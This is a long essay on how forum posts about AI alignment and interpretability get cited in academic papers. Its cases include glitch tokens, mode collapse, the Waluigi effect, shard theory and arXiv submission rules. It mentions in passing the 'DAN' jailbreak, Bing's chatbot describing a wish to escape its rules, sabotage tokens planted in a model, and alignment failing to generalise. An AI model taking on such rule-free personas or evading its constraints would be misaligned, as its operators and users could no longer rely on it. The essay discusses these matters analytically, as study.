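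The post's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Several sources then told janus that OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on examples written by people and on model answers with the highest possible rating, and had not used RLHF. janus shortened the title, added a correction at the top and published *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* so that more people would see the correction. janus pointed out that it affects the explanation but not the observations.

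A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, made the observation measurable. It defines mode collapse as a large rise in a model's confidence and a fall in the entropy of its output. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. If a model asked for a colour gives four colours 25% each, the entropy is 2 bits, but if it gives one colour 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits.

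By this measure, the effect was stronger in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF, some of which had higher entropy than the models they started from. A commenter wasn't convinced, because text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT kept writing rhyming poems even when told not to, while earlier models wrote unrhymed ones easily.

Both could be right, because a model can be quite uncertain about each next word and still always write a rhyming poem. The entropy of the next word is easy to measure, but it doesn't capture the kind of sameness the commenter noticed. A disagreement like this is hard to settle without an agreed measure.

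Researchers have since studied the narrower question of style. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) examines whether models can still write stories as different kinds of authors after alignment training. Branwen's *Generative AI mode collapse* uses "mode collapse" to mean the loss of variety after RLHF or similar training, which is close to janus's meaning.

A paper on the diversity of model outputs has good reason to cite janus for noticing the effect early, but much less reason to cite the post for the effect's size, which janus hardly measured, or its cause, which janus at first got wrong. A paper that needs a number has better sources, such as the two that G. cites. The "no" for experiments in the table is therefore mostly fair, although the random number test on its own would deserve a "yes".

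### Careful experiments that get little credit

However, the forums also contain many careful experiments that hardly anyone cites. For example, the replication of Conjecture's toy result repeated the measurements and released the code that the original lacked, which made it more useful than the original in one respect. But *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* cites the original post and the two papers from 2023 for the method, and not the replication.

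The replication is sound, but it confirmed a result that already had a source, and a paper that uses the method doesn't need to cite everyone who checked it. Researchers would have had a stronger reason to cite the replication if it had failed, because anyone relying on the toy result would have had to explain the discrepancy.

Millidge and Black's singular value post had a different problem, since researchers could already cite an earlier paper for its general idea. People cite a measurement only if they need that particular result and can't get it from a more convenient source.

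## Coined names

Only one of the five posts with a coined name in the 2022 set, "Causal Scrubbing", has an entry in the interpretability survey, even though a coined name seems likely to bring citations because it is easy to remember, search for and repeat. That name refers to something researchers can do, while three of the other four ("simulators", "shard theory" and "sharp left turn") refer to an argument or a general view of AI.

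Papers that use a named procedure, such as the "logit lens", usually cite its source, because researchers have to say where their method came from. They are less likely to cite the post that named a phenomenon, such as "glitch tokens", because they can define the phenomenon in half a sentence and cite anyone who has studied it.

### How SolidGoldMagikarp turned up

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reported that GPT-2 and GPT-3 behaved very oddly when asked to repeat certain strings of text. They did the work at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The post had 676 karma in a May 2025 copy of LessWrong's *Adversarial Examples* page. Only three posts in the 2022 set had that much or more in the spreadsheet.

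A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before a language model processes it. Developers usually build the vocabulary by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces that often occur together in a sample of text. For example, "t" and "h" become "th", and then "th" and "e" become "the". A username that appears often enough in the sample can also become a single token.

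A model tends to assign nearby vectors to tokens with related meanings. Rumbelow and Watkins were developing a way to search for prompts that make a model produce a chosen output, and wanted to see how GPT's token vectors were organised. They grouped the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that represents each group by its centre.

Then they looked up the token nearest to each centre. They kept getting the same few strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", rather than something typical of the group. They found that many of these tokens were among the closest to the average of all 50,257 vectors, after first guessing wrongly that the tokens had the shortest vectors. In GPT-J, an open model with the same basic vocabulary, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was the fifth closest.

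Web searches for the strings turned up little, so they asked ChatGPT about them and found that it repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". They then checked the whole vocabulary:

1. They put each of the 50,257 tokens into a request to repeat it and sent the requests to a version of GPT-3. Simple text matching cleared all but a few thousand.
2. They gave ChatGPT the remaining tokens in lists of 50 and asked it to repeat each list. This left 374.
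3. They divided the 374 into about 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 "merely confused" ones. The confused ones were often pieces of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics".

Rumbelow and Watkins published a list of 141 candidate tokens, which they did not consider definitive. When asked to repeat these tokens, GPT-3 sometimes gave an excuse ("I can't hear you") or a different odd token. When asked to repeat "StreamerBot", it replied "You're a jerk." Some answers also changed between attempts at temperature 0, which should always give the same output. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that rounding errors determined which answer GPT-3 gave when several had nearly equal probability.

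They also proposed a partial explanation for the odd behaviour. OpenAI had built the vocabulary from scraped web pages but trained the models on more carefully selected text. A string common in the scraped pages but nearly absent from the training text would get its own token, but the model would hardly learn what to do with it. They admitted they had no good argument for why such tokens would end up near the average.

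According to *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (2025), the leading hypothesis about the tokens' origin came out of long discussions on web forums and in the comments under these posts. Some commenters doubted Rumbelow and Watkins's interpretation of distances in such high-dimensional spaces.

### The papers on glitch tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins mostly wrote about "anomalous" or "weird" tokens. They used "glitch token" in passing, for a follow-up post about where the strings came from, but later researchers adopted that name.

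Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned the discovery into an automatic test. They started from tokens known to be unused, such as the placeholders that some developers add to a vocabulary, and scored every other token by its similarity to them:

score_i = 1 − cos(E_i, u)

E_i is the vector the model uses to compute the probability that token i comes next, and u is the average of these vectors for the unused tokens. A score near 0 is suspicious because every training step teaches the model to give wrong tokens lower probabilities, which moves the vectors of tokens that are never right in much the same direction. For models that store a separate input vector for each token, Land and Bartolo used the length of that vector, which stays small or shrinks if the token never appears.

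They then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely, and counted a token as confirmed if the model still gave it a probability below 1%. On OLMo, an open model with public training data, this confirmed 175 tokens, compared with 191 when they tested the whole vocabulary.

Their results support the explanation in the 2023 post. GPT-NeoX, whose developers built its vocabulary from the same dataset they trained it on, had 10 confirmed tokens out of 993 tested. GPT-J, which uses OpenAI's vocabulary but was trained on different text, had 200 out of 999. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

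Land and Bartolo named their paper and their software after the most famous glitch token. They cited Rumbelow and Watkins for earlier work on finding such tokens, but cited a 2024 paper by Geiping and co-authors for the term "glitch tokens".

Other papers from 2024 credited the post in various ways. *GlitchMiner* traces the attention to glitch tokens back to the discovery by "Rumbelow et al.", and *GlitchProber* gives the origin as "the Lesswrong website". *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, which classifies the tokens and their symptoms, lists the post as its first reference, but the entry has only a title, a web address and an access date, so a citation index could easily miss it.

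The MATS website lists *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* under Cooper and Watkins, because Rumbelow also appears there as Jessica Cooper. It gave the post 18 citations as of June 2026 but doesn't explain how they were counted. If the figure comes from an index, it probably includes some of the errors that affect other forum posts.

The papers above cite the post for the odd tokens, not for the prompt search named in the second half of its title. That is to be expected from papers about glitch tokens, and papers on prompt search may cite the post for the prompt search instead. But the prompt search had more precedent. A commenter pointed to a 2019 academic paper, "Universal Adversarial Triggers", which had already searched for prompts that produce a chosen output. Another reader skimmed that paper and found nothing in it like " SolidGoldMagikarp".

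### When the name outlives the reference

After 2024, researchers could define glitch tokens without referring to the post. *MUTANT* (2025), a paper on designing multilingual tokenizers, cites Geiping and co-authors for "glitch" tokens and follows Land and Bartolo's method for finding them. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) also takes its explanation of them from Geiping and co-authors, and dates the first comprehensive study to 2024.

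*When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) uses a detection tool called "Magikarp" to check whether tokens planted in a model to sabotage it would look suspicious.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) repairs glitch tokens by replacing each one with a sequence of ordinary tokens that spells the same text. This fixed 85% of them on average across ten models. For example, one model misidentified the single token "fortawesome" as a fort-building game but correctly identified "fort awesome" as an icon library.

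Their reference list omits the 2023 post but includes two newer LessWrong posts as evidence that the problem persists in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5, so they had no objection to citing the site. They needed a definition, which Land and Bartolo's peer-reviewed paper provided.

The sociologist Robert Merton described a similar pattern, "obliteration by incorporation", in which scientists absorb an idea so completely that they use it without citing its source. A fall in citations is then a sign of success. Merton's separate term "palimpsestic syndrome", for crediting an idea to a recent writer who passed it on, fits glitch tokens better because Tang and colleagues do cite somebody.

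The meaning of "glitch token" has also changed. Rumbelow and Watkins listed 141 tokens, about 0.3% of the vocabulary. Tang and colleagues call a token a glitch token if the model fails any one of three tests: repeating it, spelling it or counting its characters. By this definition, glitch tokens make up between 12% and 20% of the vocabulary in their ten models, and about a fifth of them fail only the counting test. Someone who looked up the 2023 post after reading *GlitchPatch* would find a much narrower category.

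Later papers can't easily replace the post as the source of its list of 141 tokens, so a paper that needs the list still has to cite Rumbelow and Watkins. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses the list as data and shows that many of the tokens never occur in a public collection of nine billion tokens of web text.

Clear cases of obliteration are probably easier to find in conversation than in papers. In LessWrong's review of 2022 posts, one reviewer reported using the term "safetywashing" (presenting work as more helpful to AI safety than it is) at least every week or two, but didn't know whether they had picked it up from the post under review.

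### The Waluigi effect

"Waluigi effect" also names something that chatbots supposedly do, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Luigi is a good-natured character in Nintendo's games, and Waluigi is his nasty counterpart. According to the *Waluigi Effect* entry in Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes, janus was using the phrase on the Twitter account @repligate by 20 February 2023. Cleo Nardo published "The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)" on LessWrong on 2 March. The post had 638 karma in a September 2025 copy of LessWrong's *Waluigi Effect* page.

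The "Waluigi effect" is Nardo's claim that training a model to have a good quality also makes it easier to get the opposite quality out of it. Nardo built on the idea from "Simulators" that a chatbot's text fits several possible characters at once. Nardo argued that stories often set up a rule so that somebody can break it, and that once a text has described a character in detail, describing the opposite character takes little extra information.

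Nardo also argued that the change is hard to reverse, because a rude character may be polite for a while but a polite one is never rude. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a conversation so far gives a 90% chance of a polite character and a 10% chance of a rude one who behaves well in nine replies out of ten. A single rude reply rules out the polite character, while twenty polite replies in a row only reduce the chance of the rude one from 10% to about 1.3%. In a long conversation, the chatbot would therefore tend to turn into its opposite and stay that way.

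The LessWrong page gives jailbreaks as examples of the effect, such as "DAN", a prompt that asks ChatGPT to play a character without rules. It also mentions a story in which Bing's chatbot described itself as wanting to be free of its rules. These examples show that a chatbot can play its opposite, but not that its training made this easier, since a model with no such training will also write a villain on request.

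*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, another forum post, argues that if a good quality is simple and the training text already contains both it and its opposite, further training for that quality should not make the opposite easier to bring out. A commenter on Nardo's post thought the section on chatbots trained with human feedback was "by far the weakest argued". This criticism matters because those are the chatbots most people use.

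Researchers could test the Waluigi effect by training one copy of a model to be polite, leaving another copy unchanged, and counting how many of a fixed set of prompts make each copy rude. If Nardo's claim is correct, the count should be higher for the trained copy. It is unclear whether anyone has run this comparison specifically to test the effect.

Without such a result, a paper can cite the post only for the name or the concern it raises, and many papers on jailbreaks have no reason to mention either. Shanahan and colleagues cite Nardo, but for a different post.

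### Names for arguments

Forum authors often link to the "sharp left turn" post, "Reward is not the optimization target" and the post on shard theory, but the interpretability survey cites none of them. It is unclear how often other machine learning papers cite them. Each post's claims give some idea of how such papers could use it.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares uses **sharp left turn** to name the point at which he expects an AI's abilities to extend far beyond its training while its alignment does not. He compares this jump in abilities to the difference between chimpanzees and humans, who reshape the world.

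He reasons that a system gets worse results when it is wrong about how things work, which corrects its mistaken beliefs, but that nothing similar corrects mistaken goals. His main analogy is evolution, which shaped humans to spread their genes. Humans then used their general intelligence to invent contraception.

The Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page lists several posts that use the name. In one of them, Victoria Krakovna and three co-authors break the scenario into separate claims. One of the four later reviewed the post and called the sharp left turn a special case of a broader and more widely accepted account of AI risk.

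Steven Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) compares Soares's argument that capabilities generalise further than alignment with the opposite argument, that alignment generalises further. Byrnes attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI, and is mostly pessimistic himself.

A machine learning paper can cite work closer to its own experiments. "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2022) describes a program trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Its abilities had carried over to the new levels, but its goal hadn't. This is a very small version of the problem Soares worries about, but researchers can measure it, and it already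 has a name and a conference paper.

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* claims that systems that learn from rewards will probably not come to want reward above all else. It also claims that reward is better understood as strengthening whatever computations led to it than as a statement of what is good.

In one of Turner's examples, a button press rewards a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment its network is presumably processing the rubbish and the bin, so the reward strengthens those computations. Even if the robot later learns that the button causes the reward, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because reward has never strengthened any thoughts about it.

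Turner argues that selecting systems with high reward need not produce systems that want reward, just as evolution selected for spreading genes but did not produce people who mainly want to do that. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always comes with it. If the robot's goal is the only red object in the room, training favours going to red objects just as strongly.

Turner has narrowed the post's claims since publishing it. A note from September 2023 limits them to one family of training algorithms, and an earlier edit withdrew a general statement about what rewards strengthen. One critic complained that the post now covers only a narrow, largely obsolete class of systems, and that readers come away believing something much broader. That seems too harsh, since the family includes the PPO algorithm, which developers have used to train chatbots on human feedback. A researcher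 who co-wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization" commented that the paper already contained the basic point.

The title probably accounts for many of the links. It states the whole claim in six words, so people can link to it to correct careless remarks about AI "wanting reward", which are common in forum discussions. If a paper made the same remark, a reviewer would be more likely to ask for evidence.

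**Shard theory.** *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series that includes Turner's post, applies this account of reward to people. When a baby tastes juice, the taste triggers a reward in its brain, and the reward strengthens whatever made the baby reach for the juice. After many repetitions, the baby has a "shard", a learned influence on its decisions that becomes active when juice is around. On this view, a person's many shards compete or bargain with one another.

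The three posts are also linked to each other. The pingbacks under Turner's post include the main shard theory post and Byrnes's review of the sharp left turn debate. Some of their forum links therefore come from one long discussion among people who already knew the terms.

### New names for old ideas

In LessWrong's review of 2022 posts, one reviewer used shard theory as an example of what the forums do well and badly. The reviewer credited the theory with having "coined a number of locally memetically fit names or phrases" (catchy within the community) and with getting people at AI companies to think about the structure of human values. The names had spread so widely that newcomers needed to know the basics to follow what many others were talking about.

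But the reviewer thought that almost none of the theory's true claims were original. Most had appeared elsewhere, mainly in research on predictive processing (which treats the brain as constantly predicting its own inputs) and on the mind as a group of interacting agents. The new words made it harder for alignment researchers to find that research and for people from other fields to contribute. The reviewer suggested that the forums may encourage this renaming, since "you get more credit for reinventing stuff under new names" than for pointing to existing work.

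If that is right, a coined name can raise a post's karma while lowering its citations. A neuroscientist who searches for work on competing drives won't find posts about "shards", and a reviewer who knows the older literature will ask for citations to it instead.

Several reviewers of "Simulators" thought it mostly stated things they already knew, but one of them found that having a name for those things helped a great deal in discussions with people who pictured GPT as an agent. Machine learning researchers are at least as fond of new names as forum writers are. Papers on glitch tokens alone have introduced GlitchHunter, GlitchProber, GlitchMiner, GlitchEdit, GlitchCleaner and GlitchPatch.

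Those names are for procedures, though, and each came with a comparison to earlier methods. According to the reviewer, shard theory had no such comparison. Many forum terms don't spread far enough for the lack of one to matter. Another reviewer, listing the alignment concepts they used most, named a few old ones, a few by other people and "a bunch of idiosyncratic ones" they had made up for their own purposes.

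Researchers can also keep using a catchy name when a more accurate one is available. Land and Bartolo preferred "under-trained tokens", which describes what is wrong with the tokens, but they put "glitch tokens" in the first lines of their abstract, where people searching for the popular name would find it. Two years later, Tang and colleagues cited Land and Bartolo's paper for the definition but used "glitch tokens" throughout.

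## Academic ties and the paper format

Land and Bartolo knew which words other researchers would search for, and people mostly learn that by working among those researchers. A university job, a doctorate or academic co-authors could help a forum post get cited in three ways. The author may know the older literature well enough to say what is new in the post, and may be known to the people who wrote that literature. The author may have colleagues, students and a conference audience who hear about the post and cite it. The author may also know how to turn the post into a paper that a conference or journal will accept.

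These advantages don't always come together. A doctoral student may write good papers that nobody notices, while somebody at an AI safety organisation may know many people in the field without ever having submitted a paper. The table of the 2022 set records all three advantages as a single yes or no, so it can't separate them.

### Two groups with the same subject

Interpretability allows a better comparison because two groups studied language models with similar methods, but for several years only one published much in academic venues. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the history of both groups.

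One group came out of natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. By 2016 its members were publishing studies of what neural networks learn about grammar. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on the subject in 2018. ACL, a leading NLP conference, gave interpretability its own track in 2020.

The mechanistic group began in computer vision. Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers on image classification networks. He wanted to distinguish this work, which tried to establish what neurons and weights compute, from the usual methods of the time, which highlighted the pixels that most affected an answer. The approach was new in computer vision, but some of these researchers then moved to Anthropic and in 2021 turned to language models, where NLP researchers had been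 asking the same kind of question for years.

Many people who joined the mechanistic group came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning. They often thought language models might threaten humanity and that understanding these models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 the group shared most of its results on blogs, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. It rarely used academic venues or arXiv, the free server where most machine learning papers appear before or without peer review. Some people in the alignment community argued against publishing because they thought the results could speed up the development of dangerous AI.

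Many NLP researchers therefore did not know how large the mechanistic group was becoming. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the mechanistic researchers may have taken NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

The complaints started when the mechanistic group began publishing at conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper had failed to engage with about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Other NLP researchers said on social media that particular findings were "not new", or that the newcomers kept reinventing existing tools.

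For example, activation patching replaces some of a network's internal numbers with those from another input. Nanda's popular guide to the field credited the technique to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models, but two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Reading lists in tutorials for newcomers often began with papers from 2021 or 2022, so readers could easily repeat the omission.

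An author who doesn't know the older work can't explain how a post differs from it, and a researcher who does know it may see no reason to cite the post. This mattered less for the mechanistic interpretability group because it was growing so fast. Anthropic's 2023 results on sparse autoencoders prompted many follow-up papers, even though NLP researchers had been publishing on sparse codes since 2018. Having many readers who wrote papers apparently did more for citations than knowing the earlier literature.

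Saphra and Wiegreffe put a paper in the mechanistic group if its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic or alignment community, whatever its methods. One researcher they quote also thought the difference seemed to be mainly in the authors' social networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the NLP group by 2019, and their evidence for the complaints is largely tweets by NLP researchers, so the mechanistic group might give a different account.

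Charities connected to effective altruism gave millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and students wanted to work on it, which did a lot to bring mechanistic and NLP researchers together. Many NLP researchers began calling their own work mechanistic interpretability, partly to show that they were following the conversation. Mechanistic researchers began submitting to the general machine learning conferences, and the two groups invited each other to speak at workshops. ACL also dropped a policy on preprints (papers released before peer review) that had discouraged submissions, although mechanistic researchers still tended to avoid NLP venues.

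The NLP group's conference papers had a wide audience. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) collected all the papers from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences, along with the works they cited and the works that cited them, 185,384 in all. They then trained a classifier to label papers by subject. Most citations to interpretability papers came from papers on other subjects. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from that year.

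Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in the field. Of the respondents who didn't work on interpretability, 60% said interpretability work had given them research ideas. A post on the Alignment Forum is much less likely to reach them.

Mosbach and colleagues left out work that appeared only on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or company blogs, so their study can't show how much less likely such work is to be cited. They acknowledged that they might have missed influential work this way, though some survey respondents did name blog posts. They also found that other papers mostly cite the influential interpretability papers as background. Several sources could usually serve as a background citation, so a researcher will probably pick one they already know or have heard presented.

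### A pseudonymous exception

nostalgebraist's post on the logit lens is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a post needs academic ties. The author used a pseudonym, showed no affiliation and never turned the post into a paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe still credit "nostalgebraist, 2020" for the method, next to two academic papers, and describe it as widely used in mechanistic research.

nostalgebraist doesn't seem to have had much help from knowing the literature, since a commenter had to point out the earlier paper on BERT. The post did have the right audience, though. Many mechanistic researchers read and wrote on LessWrong, and when they began submitting papers to conferences, they could bring their references with them. nostalgebraist therefore had a connection to people who would later write papers, and it hardly mattered that the connection ran through a forum instead of a university.

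"Simulators" fits this reading, since two of the first academics to cite it had already been working on an idea very close to janus's.

A pseudonym could make it harder to publish a paper version. arXiv asks for a list of authors and rules out anonymous submissions in its *Policies for Format Requirements*. A pseudonym isn't quite the same as anonymity, so it's unclear from the wording whether a moderator would accept one.

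The logit lens post shows that academic ties aren't necessary, but they could still help a great deal. That post is famous because it succeeded, and nobody has counted the pseudonymous posts that researchers ignored. The 2022 set doesn't help either, since none of its four pseudonymous posts is about interpretability.

### What a recommendation does

An author without an audience can reach readers if someone with many followers recommends the work. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied this on X (formerly Twitter). They looked for accounts with a large audience that regularly shared new arXiv papers and didn't mainly promote the owner's own research. Only two accounts qualified, AK's and Aran Komatsuzaki's.

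They collected over 8,000 papers that the two had shared between December 2018 and October 2023. They then searched for a similar paper that neither had shared, matching on nine characteristics:

- the year, the venue and whether the paper was free to read
- the number of authors
- the h-index and total citations of the first author
- the highest h-index and highest citation total among all the authors
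- the topic, which software compared using the title and abstract

This gave 6,890 pairs for AK and 955 for Komatsuzaki. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their partners. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. Weissburg and colleagues summarise this as two to three times as many citations, which is right for Komatsuzaki (about 2.6) but too high for AK (about 1.7).

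To check whether the two accounts simply pick better papers, Weissburg and colleagues compared the scores that conference reviewers had given to both papers in a pair. They found no significant difference, but could make this comparison for only 939 of 7,222 pairs.

They also used the review scores to adjust the estimate of the effect:

effect = (Y_shared − N_shared) − (Y_control − N_control)

Y is the proportion of papers with many citations, and N is the proportion with high review scores. As an invented example, suppose 60% of the shared papers and 42% of the controls have many citations, while 54% and 50% have high review scores. Subtracting the 4-point gap in review scores from the raw citation gap of 18 percentage points leaves an effect of 14 points.

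In the real data, the raw gap was 19 points when "many citations" meant the top half of papers, 16 for the top quarter and 9 for the top tenth. The adjusted gaps were smaller but all clearly above zero.

The adjustment works only if review scores capture whatever made the two accounts choose a paper. That is doubtful, because people who recommend papers every day probably learn to spot what others will find exciting, while reviewers are supposed to judge other things. Reviewers may also have seen the recommendation before scoring the paper. Randomised experiments avoid both problems, and Weissburg and colleagues mention two from other fields that found no significant effect of tweets on citations. They reply that machine learning researchers use X much more and that the two accounts have far more followers than those in earlier studies.

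The study is fairly good evidence that papers by equally prominent authors can get quite different citation counts, and that attention from the right person probably explains some of the difference. It can't show whether academics get more of this attention than outsiders, because it deliberately matched authors by prominence. The authors whose papers AK shared most often included senior researchers with dozens of shared papers each, but senior researchers also write a lot of papers.

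For forum posts, how the two accounts work matters more than the medians. Weissburg and colleagues required the accounts to share new arXiv papers, and AK and Komatsuzaki posted half of the papers they shared within a day of release. A post that exists only on LessWrong is very unlikely to be recommended this way, however good it is.

### Getting a post onto arXiv

In August 2022 a forum user urged others to put more of their posts on arXiv. The main argument was that posts would then appear in Google Scholar, reach people through newsletters and feeds that follow arXiv, and collect visible citations, which would attract more readers, some of whom would cite the work in turn. An arXiv version would also establish who had the idea first, and machine learning researchers would feel more comfortable citing it than a forum post.

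The user thought that submitting to arXiv could take less than an hour if all went well, but that most LessWrong posts didn't belong there. In the user's view, even Cotra's "Without specific countermeasures", a personal favourite, wouldn't quite fit, though a magazine such as *MIT Technology Review* might suit it.

A former research consultant added in the comments that their summaries of evidence for companies and governments had almost always left out work that Google Scholar and similar databases didn't list. A few months later, *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* criticized the forums for offering no easy way to cite a post. Branwen replied that a handful of hidden tags had been enough to get his website into Google Scholar, although he also merges duplicate entries by hand.

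arXiv doesn't referee papers, but volunteer moderators check each submission. Its *Submission Guidelines* ask for "refereeable scientific contributions" that follow the accepted standards of scholarly communication. According to its *Policies for specific content types*, it typically refuses opinion pieces, proposals for future research, very short work and research by undergraduates. Many forum posts fall into at least one of these categories.

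The rules leave a lot to judgement. The moderator of arXiv's language processing section wrote in *Moderating principles* (2022) that you mostly know a scholarly article when you see one, borrowing a phrase from the US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart. The moderator had started keeping notes on marginal cases to make decisions more consistent.

Nanda tested the advice on his grokking post, which reported careful experiments and already had an introduction and a list of contributions. He printed the web page to a PDF and submitted it to arXiv, which rejected it as a "Blog post", a type of content it doesn't accept. One commenter blamed the formatting and added that Tom Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, apparently thought well of the analysis itself. Nanda hired someone for about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX, the typesetting system that most machine learning researchers use. arXiv rejected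 that version too, without an explanation.

Formatting alone therefore can't explain both refusals, unless the typeset version still read too much like a blog post. Another commenter had made a Word document look like a LaTeX paper and had it accepted without trouble. Nanda's academic ties didn't help him here. A few months later the same experiments appeared as a paper, after Lawrence Chan did most of the rewriting. Nanda seems to have lacked a collaborator with the time and skill to write a conference paper.

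Academic ties did give authors one formal advantage. In 2022 a first-time submitter with a university email address could often post to arXiv without an endorsement from an established author, while an independent writer might have to ask around for one. Two people in the discussion offered to help with this. The science journalist Jones (2026) reports that a university address has not been enough since 21 January 2026, because arXiv wanted to curb a rise in fraudulent submissions. A new author now needs an endorsement from someone established in the same field. A doctoral student can probably get one from a supervisor, but it may be harder for someone who knows other researchers only through a forum.

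Conceptual posts are also harder to turn into arXiv papers. As arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), its computer science section now takes review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review. According to The Decoder, arXiv doesn't consider this a new rule, because such papers were never an official content type and moderators had accepted them at their discretion. Ordinary research papers aren't affected. The announcement came too late to affect the 2022 posts in their first years, but anyone converting a post like "Reward is not the optimization target" today would have to take it into account.

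### The work of converting a post

In the 2022 discussion, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks suggested a rule of thumb that posts taking less than 300 hours of work probably shouldn't go on arXiv. He warned that moderators had told some professors they would probably reject papers at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project, and said that submissions should look like conference papers. He also recommended putting philosophical pieces mainly in the section on computers and society.

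David Manheim replied with the example of a paper on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. Scott Garrabrant had written a forum post that sorted the ways this can happen, and Manheim pushed to turn it into a paper. He thought the post had taken much less than 300 hours of specific work, though it drew on a lot of earlier thinking. The discussion around the post took perhaps fifty hours, and several people shared about a hundred more hours of extending the argument, drawing diagrams and typesetting. The paper received 7 citations in its first year and 50 more by the time of Manheim's reply.

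Manheim's second example was a post about why people work on agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised decision-makers. Its main author estimated that the post took under 20 hours to write, and logged 89 hours converting it into a paper. Manheim spent another 20 to 60 hours on the paper, for a total of about 150.

Much of this time went into new text, figures and references, which Manheim considered real improvements, unlike adopting a more scholarly style and adjusting LaTeX margins. An academic with several published papers has already learned to do most of this, so converting a post into a paper takes them less work than it takes a typical forum author.

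This paper had been on arXiv for about a year when Manheim wrote, and Google showed no citations to it. He saw nothing wrong with that, since technical work attracts more attention and the paper now gave people a more authoritative source for the arguments. But the comparison with the Goodhart paper suggests that being on arXiv mostly makes a paper easier to cite. Other authors still need a reason to mention its subject, and Goodhart's law comes up wherever people train a system to maximise a score.

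Steven Byrnes paid someone to write scripts that turned his series of posts introducing brain-like AI into a PDF, but arXiv refused it without giving a reason. Byrnes thought the reason might have been the single-column layout, the casual tone with funny pictures, or the unusual mix of subjects with little mathematics. He put it on OSF instead, a server with looser rules.

One commenter went further, claiming that arXiv's moderators particularly disliked independent researchers without doctorates and that nobody could appeal their decisions. arXiv does allow appeals, according to *Appealing a moderation decision*, but it may first require acceptance by a conventional journal, and it sometimes refuses papers even then. Manheim had submitted papers without an affiliation, including one he later considered too poor for arXiv, and never had trouble. These few anecdotes come from people who chose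 to comment, and they don't show how often arXiv refuses forum posts.

### When the paper collects the citations

Korbak's post on fine-tuning, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, came after the paper it draws on. Korbak opens the post by explaining that it is largely based on a paper for EMNLP, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022). The paper went on arXiv on 23 May 2022 and appeared that December in *Findings*, a companion volume to the conference's main proceedings. Its listed affiliations are the University of Sussex, where Korbak was a doctoral student, and New York University.

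The subject is how to train a language model with rewards without degrading it. If training only maximises the reward r(x) of each text x, the ideal model produces only the highest-scoring text. In an earlier experiment, researchers rewarded a model for any text that contained the word "Paris". One mention earned the full reward, but the model learned to repeat the word as often as it could.

Developers usually prevent this by penalising the model for moving away from its original version:

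J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original, and KL is a measure of how far apart their probabilities are. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Many people regarded the penalty as a useful hack. Korbak and his co-authors showed that the best possible model under this formula is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief using evidence. The original model is the prior, and the reward supplies the evidence.

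An invented example with three possible texts and β = 1 shows the difference:

| Text | Original probability | Reward | Reward only | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.17 |

Trained on rewards alone, the model ends up writing only C, which the original model rarely produced. With the penalty, it favours B and keeps some of its variety.

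Several forum readers disagreed with the post's assumption that variety is worth preserving. One argued that if people want diverse answers, they should reward diversity directly. Korbak thought the answer depended on whether people want a decision-maker or a model of human-written text. The exchange makes the post worth reading, but a researcher who needs a source for the formula will cite the paper, which has the same result and passed peer review.

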